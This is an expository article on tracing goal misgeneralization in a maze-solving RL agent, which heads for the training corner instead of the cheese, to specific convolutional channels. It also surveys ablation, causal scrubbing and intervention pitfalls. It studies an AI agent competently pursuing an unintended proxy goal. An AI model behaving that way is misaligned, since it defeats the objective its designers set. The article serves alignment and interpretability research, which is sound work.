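# Can goal misgeneralization be traced to specific channels of a neural network?

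## The maze agent and the goal it learned

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. A well-studied case is a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went past the turning to the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. The mouse is controlled by a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts, so its preference for the corner was learned rather than programmed. Is that preference located in an identifiable part of the network, or is it spread throughout?

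Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, suggested that the failure "may be localizable to specific channels". A channel is one of the many parallel grids of numbers that the network computes to turn an image into a move. Betley found channels that pointed to the cheese in familiar mazes and often pointed to the top-right corner in unfamiliar ones. The study was a final project for the ARENA training programme, published as a forum post, and Betley described it as nothing groundbreaking. It covers a single trained network, so its findings depend heavily on the details of that network and on how failure is defined.

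### Skill without the right goal

The mouse comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which also gave the failure its usual definition. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and a reward function, R, sets the reward for each step. Situations outside the range of the agent's training data are called "out of distribution". An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in such situations because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function, R′. Langosco and colleagues call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. For the mouse, R rewards reaching the cheese, and R′ would reward reaching the corner.

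An agent can also fail out of distribution by losing its skill. A mouse that walks into walls or goes back and forth in a dead end also misses the cheese, but no goal explains its path. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why the difference matters using an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what is rewarding. Improving the first model normally makes the agent more reliable, but if the second model is wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

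Langosco and colleagues also turned the distinction into a calculation that compares two probabilities for a path τ that the agent followed. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent with a given goal would produce τ, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a "device", a fixed rule that merely maps observations to actions, would produce τ, averaged over many such rules. The policy, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. They tried this on paths that they had scripted in a simple grid. The probability that an agent had produced the paths was 0.9999 for those leading to where the goal used to be and about 0.07 for those imitating a loss of skill.

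The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the maze networks the researchers instead watched what the mouse did and proposed a goal that fit. They acknowledge that other goals might fit as well. With either method, the definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent can satisfy it whether the corner preference sits in three channels or in all of them. The claim about channels therefore needs separate evidence.

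Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skill rather than memorise sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy, R′, that correlates with R during training and diverges from it later. These conditions don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. That depends on what is easier to learn with the given network and training method, and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that rely on simpler features or offer more frequent reward. Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post on work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, includes a language model that asks redundant questions.

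### The mazes, the training and the fifteen networks

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generate a new level each time, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few levels. Each maze sits on a 25 by 25 grid, and walls fill the space around smaller mazes. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The corridors contain no loops or sealed-off areas, so exactly one shortest path joins any two open squares.

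Betley noticed another regularity in the mazes. Counting rows and columns from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. Only the remaining squares vary, and an open one is always a straight piece of corridor with exits on two opposite sides. Betley wondered whether a network trained on less regular mazes would develop channels with meanings as simple as "go up". Studying this network alone can't settle that question, which is a reason for caution about applying the result to other settings.

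*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest description of the agent. At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the whole maze. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, right, down, left and staying put. It has no memory, so these probabilities depend only on the current image.

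Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that lets the agent play, makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy. That expectation comes from the network's second output, the "critic", which estimates future reward. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode, and nothing for anything else, including standing in the corner. The reward was therefore correct throughout training. A discount of 0.1 per cent per step made a quick route worth slightly more than a slow one.

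They repeated this training with different rules for placing the cheese. Mini and colleagues count fifteen networks, numbered n = 1 to n = 15, where network n was trained with cheese only on open squares within the top-right n × n squares of the maze. With n = 1, the cheese is always in the corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. With larger regions, the cheese can be outside the corner, so the rewards can differ, but the agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

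The channel studies use the network with n = 5. For this network, a maze is in distribution when the cheese lies inside the top-right 5 × 5 region and out of distribution otherwise. In training, heading for the corner brings the mouse close to the cheese but often not onto it, so the network must have learned something about the cheese as well. Out of distribution, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, so researchers can compare successes and failures within one fixed set of parameters. The n = 1 and n = 2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region at all. Mini and colleagues chose the n = 5 network because they thought it would be interesting. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post in which they first reported their work, it was the only one of the networks they had examined by then.

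### Where the mouse has to choose

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so we can't tell from the mouse's route to the cheese which of the two it is heading for. The informative mazes have a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. In the small maze below, `#` is a wall, a dot is an open square, M is the mouse's starting square, C is the cheese, T is the top-right corner and D is the decision square.

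```
. . . # . . T
. # # # . # #
. . . . . # .
# # . # # # .
. . . . . . .
# # . # # # #
M . D . . . C
```

From M the mouse can only go right. At D it can keep going right and reach the cheese in four steps, or go up towards the corner, ten steps away. The cheese is in the bottom row, outside the top-right 5 × 5 region, so the maze is out of distribution for the n = 5 network. If the cheese were on the route from D to T, there would be no decision square.

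Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the 5 × 5 region. Although these mazes were selected to expose failure, the n = 5 agent still reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them.

Whether the mouse reaches the cheese is also partly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight line between those two squares. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes, against 71.4 per cent for always guessing "reaches the cheese". The greater each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese. A mouse that must walk along corridors has no use for the third distance once it knows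 the number of steps, yet the prediction got slightly worse without it. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese helps to trigger the pursuit of it, though they are more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps.

These results do not fit well with a definition that gives the agent one behavioural objective R′. An agent that pursued only the corner would not turn aside for the cheese in most of these mazes. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals, with the maze determining which one prevails. "The corner" is itself a simplification, since in some mazes the mouse stops well short of it, and in a few it reaches neither the corner nor the cheese. An account in terms of channels therefore has to explain why the same network takes the cheese branch at one decision square and the corner branch at another.

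### Layers, channels and activations

The maze image is a grid of numbers that represent colours. A convolutional layer slides a small window, the *filter*, across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the filter's weights, adds them up, and puts the sum in the matching position of a new grid. This new grid is a *channel*, and each number in it is an *activation*. A filter that responds to yellow would produce a channel of small activations with one large activation where the cheese is. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input. Later channels can therefore respond to combinations, such as an open corridor with cheese at its end.

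The filter weights are parameters and stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every image. When a researcher reports that a channel "goes wrong" in unfamiliar mazes, the filter has not changed, but its activations no longer match what they matched in training.

Two groups of channels matter for the mouse. The first is about halfway through the network, in a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels while moving the cheese around a maze and picked out eleven whose activations visibly followed it. These *cheese-tracking channels* are numbers 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. There may be more than eleven, because selection by eye can miss channels that carry the same information in a less visible form.

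The second group, the channels in Betley's suggestion, is in the last convolutional layer. After this layer, the network arranges all the activations in one long row, and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the row into a choice of action. Betley added up each channel's activations and found that for some channels, a high total went with moving in a particular direction, such as "up" for channel 121. These are the *direction channels*. The first group carries information about where the cheese is, and the second about which way to go. The network could register the cheese correctly at the halfway point and still produce a direction that leads to the corner.

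Channel numbering restarts in every layer, so the same number can refer to different channels in the two studies. Channel 7 is one of the eleven cheese-tracking channels, but Betley's list of ten direction channels also includes a channel 7, interpreted as "up or right". These are different filters in different layers, so a finding about one is not evidence about the other.

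## What it takes to show that a failure sits in a few channels

A direction channel that points to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere is a weaker finding than it may seem. The mouse's action depends only on the output of the last convolutional layer, so whatever draws the mouse to the corner must show up there in some form, even if it arose much earlier. Betley's suggestion is informative because it concerns *specific* channels, but it could mean any of five things, most of them harder to show than the one before:

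1. A channel's activation correlates with the direction of the cheese.
2. That correlation breaks down out of distribution.
3. The channel's activation causes the mouse to move in a particular direction.
4. A small set of channels accounts for most of the failures.
5. Changing that set makes the mouse pursue the cheese, at little cost elsewhere.

### From a correlation to a repair

To test the correlation, researchers can run the network on many mazes and record the sum S of the channel's activations in each. For a direction d and a threshold t, the channel's *reliability* is

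P(cheese lies in direction d | S > t).

Among mazes where the channel is strongly active, it is the share in which the path to the cheese begins with a step in direction d. This share needs a baseline because "up" is often correct in the training mazes, whatever the channel does. The channel is informative only if the path begins in direction d more often when S exceeds t than it does in general.

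To see whether the correlation breaks, we compare reliability in mazes with the cheese inside the top-right 5 × 5 region and mazes with the cheese outside it. The two groups should otherwise be alike, but in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, the decision squares in the in-distribution mazes, where the cheese is inside the region, were on average closer to the cheese and the corner. Betley did not control for this difference and warned that it probably exaggerates the contrast in reliability.

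A drop in reliability matters only if the mouse keeps following the channel. The *readout* measures how often it does:

P(agent moves in direction d | S > t).

If a channel's reliability falls while its readout stays high, the mouse still moves in the direction the channel indicates, even though the cheese is often elsewhere. Betley found this pattern for channels 121 and 73. If readout falls while reliability holds, the channel still indicates the cheese's direction correctly, but something else determines the mouse's move.

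Neither frequency shows that the channel causes the move, since the channel may only track it. To test for causation, researchers have to change the channel while leaving the rest of its layer alone. If an "up" channel causes upward moves, lowering it when it is highly active should make "up" less likely, and raising it when it is inactive should make "up" more likely. Researchers should then make the same change to control channels from the same layer that have similar average activations and similarly strong connections to the next layer, but no link to direction d. If changing the controls shifts the mouse's moves just as much, the effect may come from disturbing the network in general.

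A channel can pass that test and still explain few failures. To see how many failures a set of channels explains, we need the outcomes of the same mazes with and without an intervention on the set:

repair share = failures that become successes ÷ all original failures

damage share = successes that become failures ÷ all original successes

The success rate alone can hide both repair and damage. At the success rate Mini and colleagues measured, the agent would reach the cheese in about 710 of 1,000 decision-square mazes. An intervention with a repair share of 30 per cent and a damage share of 10 per cent would repair 87 of the 290 failures and spoil 71 of the 710 successes. The success rate would rise only from 71 to 72.6 per cent, although the outcome would change in 158 mazes.

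A layer with 128 channels contains about 265 million sets of five, and some of these will repair many failures in any given batch of mazes by luck. Researchers therefore need to choose the set on one batch, measure its repair share on fresh mazes, and compare that with the repair shares of matched control sets of the same size.

The set of channels should also be no larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns such requirements into statistical tests for *circuits*, the small subnetworks that researchers propose as the cause of some behaviour in a language model. The tests assess how well the circuit alone preserves the behaviour, how localised the behaviour is, and whether the circuit contains superfluous parts. It reports that two of six published circuits could lose 20 per cent of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the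 full model. Even a closely studied circuit may therefore be larger than the behaviour requires.

An intervention can improve results in one batch of mazes without repairing the mouse's goal. If the cheese is always in the bottom-right corner, as in Betley's experiment with channel 121 switched off, the mouse seldom needs to go up, so silencing an "up" channel can help even if the mouse is no more drawn to cheese than before. A mouse with a repaired goal should also find cheese at the top left, where it often has to go up, and in mazes of other sizes. Its damage share should be low in familiar mazes too, because an intervention that helps only when the cheese is far from the training corner may have replaced one location preference with another.

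### Where the wrong direction begins

Suppose the mouse stands on a decision square, with the cheese to the right and the corner above, and goes up. The error could have started in the "up" channel, whose filter may respond to a corridor feature that went with cheese in training, even though the earlier layers represent the cheese's position correctly and do not yet favour either path. It could also have started after the direction channels. They may correctly give "right" a stronger signal than "up", while the fully connected layers give "up" too much weight. Or it could have started in an earlier layer whose output already favours the corner, in which case the "up" channel only transmits the error.

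Reliability and readout help identify a fault in the fully connected layers, because in that case the channels point to the cheese but the mouse doesn't follow them. These measures can't distinguish a channel that encodes the wrong thing from one that passes on a choice made earlier in the network, because in both cases reliability falls and readout stays high. In training, the mouse nearly always went to the cheese, so a channel that means "the cheese is up" would look almost the same as one that means "the network is about to go up."

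To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene before the channel as well as on it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, defines the relevant terms. The *total effect* of a component is the change in the output when researchers alter the component and let everything after it respond. The *direct effect* is the part of that change that reaches the output without passing through other components, and the *indirect effect* is the rest.

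In the maze network, researchers could alter the activations halfway through and measure the total effect on the mouse's move. They could then repeat the change while holding the direction channels at their original values. If the effect disappeared, it would have travelled through those channels. They would then be carrying a failure that began earlier in the network, although silencing them might still stop the mouse from going to the corner.

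### Why single-channel effects do not add up

Betley hypothesizes that many components of the maze network each push for an action and that the last layers combine the pushes. On this view, the mouse goes to the cheese if the combined push towards it is greater than the combined push towards the corner.

Suppose five channels each push the mouse towards the corner with a strength of 2, for a total of 10. The push towards the cheese is 7 in one maze and 9 in another, so the mouse goes to the corner in both. We then remove channels.

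| Channels removed | Push to corner | Choice if cheese push is 7 | Choice if cheese push is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | corner | corner |
| any one | 8 | corner | cheese |
| any two | 6 | cheese | cheese |

In the maze with a cheese push of 7, removing any one of the five channels changes nothing. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they cause the failure. In the maze with a cheese push of 9, removing any one of them repairs the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Every channel does exactly the same thing in both mazes, but the five shares of blame add up to 0 per cent in the first and 500 per cent in the second.

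The same distortion affects averages over many mazes. Suppose the corner push is 10 in each of 100 failures and the cheese push is above 8 in 30 of them. Removing any one of the five channels lowers the corner push to 8, which repairs those 30 failures. Each channel then has a repair share of 30 per cent, and the five shares sum to 150 per cent. If the cheese push were below 8 in every failure, each share would be zero. A channel's repair share thus depends on how many failures had a cheese push nearly as strong as the corner push, as well as on how strongly the channel pushes.

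We can make the shares add up to 100 per cent by removing the channels in every possible order and, for each order, crediting the channel whose removal flips the choice. Each of the five channels then gets 20 per cent of the credit on average. This average, called the Shapley value, is the same in both mazes. It divides credit fairly, but it doesn't show that removing one channel is enough to flip the choice in one maze while the other requires removing two. We have to test sets of channels directly to find that out.

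The effects of channels in real networks also don't simply add up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that many behaviours arise from structured interactions among components in several layers. One channel may matter only when another is active, or may weaken another's effect. Testing one channel at a time can't reveal such dependence.

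### Three ways to remove a channel

"Removing" a channel means replacing its activations with other values, and the choice of values affects the result. *Zero ablation* sets the activations to 0. *Mean ablation* sets them to their average over many inputs. *Resampling ablation* replaces them with the channel's activations on another, randomly chosen input.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a component's value with its value on a random other input. When researchers hypothesise that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it has no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network would work with any value in its place, since a large enough number would break almost any network. Resampling keeps the component's usual range and variation but removes its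 connection to the current input. Zeros and averages change the range and variation too, so they may help or harm performance for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

In the maze network, channel 121 often has values near 0, so setting it to 0 imitates a state that occurs normally. But channel 7 in the same layer stays between about 20 and 55, and Betley concluded that zeroing it makes little sense. Replacing a channel's activations with their average can also be a problem. Betley found high activations in channel 121 only near the mouse's position, so an average over mazes with the mouse in different places would probably show weak activation across the whole grid, a pattern that no single maze produces.

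A drawback of resampling is that the result depends on which mazes supply the replacements. An "up" channel copied from a maze where it was strongly active, for example, will push the mouse up in the new maze. Researchers therefore have to average over many mazes. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative inputs for each ablation and still found that the effect varied substantially from one replacement to the next. Resampling is a good test of whether information matters, but a poor guide to how the mouse would behave with no "up" signal.

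### Testing a whole explanation at once

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from one component to a complete explanation. Researchers write the explanation as a diagram showing which parts of the network compute which quantities. The diagram implies which activations are interchangeable. If a component represents only whether the cheese is up, its activations in one maze should work equally well in any other maze where the answer is the same. Activations of components left out of the diagram should be interchangeable between all mazes. The method makes all these replacements at once, working backwards from the output to the input, and measures how much of the original performance remains.

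Redwood Research tried this on two small networks and found that simple explanations that had looked plausible missed a good deal. The first network checks whether parentheses are balanced. A score of 100 per cent meant performance as good as the original network's, and 0 per cent meant performance with randomly shuffled labels. Two partial explanations scored 88 and 84 per cent, but the more specific explanation that combined them scored 72 per cent. The second network was a language model that continues repeated patterns, for instance by predicting B after A when "AB" occurred earlier. The first explanation of this behaviour recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. Allowing for several additional routes of information raised the figure to 86 per cent.

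For the maze agent, one could use causal scrubbing to test the hypothesis that channel 121 affects the mouse's move only through whether the cheese is up against the rival hypothesis that it does so only through whether the corner is up. Both hypotheses permit the same replacements wherever the paths to the cheese and the corner coincide. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it distinguishes them poorly when they usually do, so this test needs decision squares, where the two paths diverge.

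An explanation can score well and still be incomplete. Redwood Research describes networks in which one part applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses it where it fails. An explanation that omits the suppressing part can score well on inputs where the rule works. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to an explanation to see whether the score gets worse.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the main contribution of causal scrubbing was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. He thinks nobody has very faithfully explained a network beyond toy size. A commenter replied that researchers had used the method with decent success on small networks. The maze network is small by current standards but much larger than a parenthesis checker needs to be, so a high score for a few-channel explanation of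 it would be notable.

### Activations that the network never produces

Replacing activations with individually normal values can still produce an abnormal combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose that the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first unit's value from the first input and the second unit's value from the second gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle because its distance from the centre is r√2. The proof extends to every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Swapping one channel between two mazes while leaving the others unchanged combines values from two inputs in the same way.

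Such unnatural activations are sometimes harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. In other cases they activate a hidden pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ from four activations and passes the result on only if it is positive. The result is zero or negative for every natural input in the example, so the unit stays silent. The researchers then added the average difference between class A and class B to the activations of a class B input. This raised the unit's result to 0.5, which alone changed the output to class A. The intervention had the expected effect, but through a unit that plays no part in how the network normally recognises class A. In another example they constructed, the same intervention looked harmless in one context and changed the answer in another.

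Researchers run a greater risk when they search for the *combination* of activations that works best. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a search can succeed for the wrong reason. A combination of activations corresponds to a direction in the space of all possible activations. Take a "disconnected" direction u, along which inputs A and B differ but which has no effect on the output. Take also a "dormant" direction w, along which A and B have the same value but which would affect the output if it changed. The search may settle on the mixture (u + w)/√2. If a and b are the values of A and B along u, copying this mixture from A into B gives

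new activation = activation on B + ½(a − b)(u + w).

The difference along u has no effect, but half of it now appears along w and changes the output. This makes it look as if the researchers have found where the network stores the feature, but the intervention itself created the effect. Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a layer of a real language model that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed their further checks, so the method can work.

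Ordinary interventions seldom seem to rely on hidden pathways that nobody planted. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which interventions relied on them. In one task, a model had to continue a sentence about, say, a king with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of one optimised search's successes ran mostly through them. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions showed signs of relying on hidden pathways. A restricted search in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B gave a more worrying result, with about 30 per cent of the successes on a grammar task depending on abnormal activity in later layers. Liu and Chen's check can also miss pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

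One safeguard is to measure how far the altered activations are from normal ones, but Liu and Chen found that distance was a poor guide. On the he-or-she task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations, by two common measures, than those that succeeded properly. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later units back into their normal ranges and checking whether the effect survived. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' outputs, flags activations beyond a set distance. It classes them as harmful if their effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs, although a genuine cause can also have an effect that large.

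In the maze network, switching off a channel that is often silent is probably safer than adding large values or optimising a mixture of channels. Researchers could also repeat the check on later units. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how abnormal the altered activations are and testing the intervention in several contexts.

### Compensation and shared channels

An ablation can also hide a component's importance. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer, which gathers information from earlier words, a later attention layer often took over part of its work. For example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. For most prompts and layers, the effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect on the answer, though the researchers had expected it to be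 at least as large. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so encourages backups.

This kind of compensation is less of a problem for the direction channels. The network computes all channels of a layer side by side, so removing one cannot change the others within the same step, and only the fully connected layers come after them. The cheese-tracking channels are halfway through the network, so many more layers after them could compensate. Over a whole run through a maze, a mouse that researchers have diverted towards the cheese may also turn back at the next square, so an intervention can change the move at the decision square without changing the outcome.

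The channel may also be the wrong unit to study. Suppose that a network represents the pull of the cheese, x, and the pull of the corner, y, in two channels:

channel a = x + y

channel b = x − y

Neither channel represents cheese or corner alone, but later layers can recover the cheese signal x as (a + b)/2 and the corner signal y as (a − b)/2. If we set channel a to 0, the recovered value of x becomes (x − y)/2, so the corner distorts the cheese signal. To remove only the corner signal, we would have to set both channels to their average, (a + b)/2. Switching off channels therefore can't isolate the corner preference, even though it has an exact location in this network.

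A network can also represent more features than it has units, so features must share units. This is called *superposition*. Makelov and colleagues cite plentiful evidence that features in language models correspond better to combinations of activations than to single components. It is an open question whether the same holds for the maze network, whose direction channels have unusually simple interpretations. Even a channel with a clear main meaning may carry other information, which an ablation would also remove. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) observes that interpretability studies often don't explicitly define their basic causal units. Failing to find responsible channels would therefore not prove that the corner preference is spread throughout the network.

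### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even if one set of channels passes every test so far, another set might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different parts of this network that each computed XOR perfectly when isolated. On average, each part could be interpreted as a system of logic gates in about 536 ways.

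They also worked in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to places in the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. Of the networks they trained with different sizes and random seeds, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one interpretation based on isolated parts. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

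These networks are tiny, and reproducing XOR perfectly is an easy standard to meet. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three units each, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a network like the mouse's. Researchers can also test an explanation of the mouse's failure against thousands of varied mazes, rather than only the four possible inputs of XOR.

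Méloux and colleagues note that, for some purposes, an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control the mouse can use any set of channels that works on new mazes. Explaining how the failure arises is harder, because two sets may both repair it but imply different mechanisms. A few channels can therefore be enough to change the outcome even if the failure doesn't sit in them.

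### Finding the place and fixing the problem

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to change a behaviour is the place it comes from. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could state correctly, and located each one with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. The researchers also edited the model's weights to replace each fact with a false one, and compared how well this worked in different layers.

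At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. Hase and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit. The tracing result was most closely related to success when they designed the edit to resemble causal tracing, but even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose one.

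Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit of this type can work by creating a dormant pathway of the kind described above, whether or not the layer stores the fact. If so, causal tracing could correctly locate a fact and still be little help in choosing where to edit it.

Some of the five claims about the maze agent can therefore be true without the others. Researchers might repair the mouse's behaviour by changing channels that had nothing to do with the original failure, for instance by strengthening the pull of the cheese until it outweighs an untouched pull towards the corner. They might also find the source of the corner preference but be unable to change it without harming the mouse's ability to navigate. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit in the expected place doesn't show that the place was necessary or the best one. It also doesn't show that edits work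 better where the localisation is stronger. To test these points in the maze network, researchers would have to try comparable changes in other channels and layers and compare the repair and damage shares.

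## Observation: what the late channels signal in familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Most of what we know about the direction channels comes from Jan Betley's forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, which covers the last convolutional layer of the n = 5 network. Betley first looked for channels that carry a direction, then compared their behaviour in familiar mazes, where the cheese was inside the top-right 5 × 5 region, and unfamiliar mazes, where it was outside that region.

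### Two mazes that differ by one wall

Betley made two mazes that differed by a single wall square. To get the cheese, the mouse had to go up in the first maze and right in the second. Betley ran the network on both mazes and compared the activations. If part of the network has the same activations in both, it can't encode which way to go. If its activations differ a lot, it may encode the direction, or it may just respond to the wall.

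Channel 121 differed a lot between the two mazes and had the strongest effect, though other channels behaved similarly. The last step of this layer sets negative activations to zero, so Betley could summarise the channel by adding up its activations without positive and negative values cancelling out. The network itself never computes this sum, which ignores where in the grid the activity lies. The fully connected layers give each position its own weights, so the channel can affect the mouse's move differently in two mazes with the same sum.

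Betley also rotated both mazes by quarter turns, which gave eight images, two for each direction. In the two images where the path to the cheese led up, channel 121 had sums of 36.7 and 35.3. In the other six, the sums ranged from 1.4 to 10.4. The path leads up in only one orientation of each maze, so each maze produced one of the high sums. A channel responding only to the wall square that differs between the mazes would not produce this pattern.

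### From eight images to thousands of mazes

Eight images of two nearly identical mazes are weak evidence, so Betley generated 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar mazes, all full-size (25 by 25), and put the mouse on a random square from which it could go up. In both groups, the sum of channel 121 tended to be high when the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese. This link was much stronger in familiar mazes, where a sum above 30 meant that the mouse almost certainly had to go up. In unfamiliar mazes, the mouse often had to go another way even when the sum was above 30.

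Random squares make for an easy test, because the routes to the cheese and to the corner often begin with the same step. Betley therefore used decision squares and kept only mazes in which channel 121 had a sum above 30. For 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar such mazes, Betley recorded which goal lay up and whether "up" was the mouse's most likely move. The same comparison for channel 73, which seems to mean "right", gave very similar results.

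The table combines Betley's results as percentages of mazes. "That way" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73. The last two columns are sums of the relevant cells. Reliability is how often the cheese lay that way, and readout is how often the mouse went that way.

| Channel and mazes | Mouse goes that way, cheese is there | Mouse goes that way, corner is there | Mouse goes elsewhere, cheese is that way | Mouse goes elsewhere, corner is that way | Reliability | Readout |
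|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121, familiar | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| 121, unfamiliar | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 39.1 | 95.1 |
| 73, familiar | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| 73, unfamiliar | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 | 33 | 98 |

When channel 121 is highly active in an unfamiliar maze, the mouse still goes up about 95 per cent of the time, but the cheese is in that direction only 39 per cent of the time. With 1,000 mazes in each group, the sampling error is at most about three percentage points, so chance can't explain a fall of 60 points.

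This pattern is the main reason to suspect that the failure can be traced to particular channels. Betley's interpretation is that the fully connected layers use a high sum in channel 121 as a sign that "the path to the cheese is up". This works almost perfectly in familiar mazes. In unfamiliar mazes, the layers respond to the channel in the same way, but it no longer indicates the path to the cheese. If this is right, the fault lies in what activates the channel.

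The table has no column for mazes in which neither the cheese nor the corner was up, because this never happened when channel 121 had a sum above 30. A decision square can have another exit that leads to neither, so the channel could have pointed into a dead end, but it still indicated a route to a sensible destination. We would expect this if the mouse kept its ability to navigate and lost only the right goal.

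### "Go up" or "the cheese is up"

Betley's table doesn't show whether channel 121 encodes the cheese's position wrongly or only passes on a choice made in an earlier layer. The second reading is simpler, because "the mouse is about to go up" fits a high sum well in both groups of mazes, while "the cheese is up" fits well only in familiar ones.

Betley writes that if the hypothesis about competing pushes is right, the question of how goal misgeneralization happens reduces to why the components become active on the path to the top right. In a footnote, Betley offers "a wild guess" that training first taught the mouse to go to the corner, then to the cheese, and ended once the mouse always succeeded, before the old goal had disappeared. One could test this on copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If the guess is right, channel 121 should follow the corner more closely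 in the early copies than in the late ones.

Channel 121 pointed to the corner in only five of the 1,000 familiar mazes, and in three of those the mouse did not go up. Channel 73 did so in 2 per cent of familiar mazes, and the mouse never went right in them. In unfamiliar mazes, by contrast, channel 121 pointed to the corner 609 times and the mouse followed it 604 times. So a highly active channel does not by itself determine the mouse's move. In familiar mazes it could be outweighed, presumably by other channels that steered the mouse towards the cheese. Five mazes are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the mouse may also fail because the channels that would normally outweigh channel 121 are too weak when the cheese is far from the corner.

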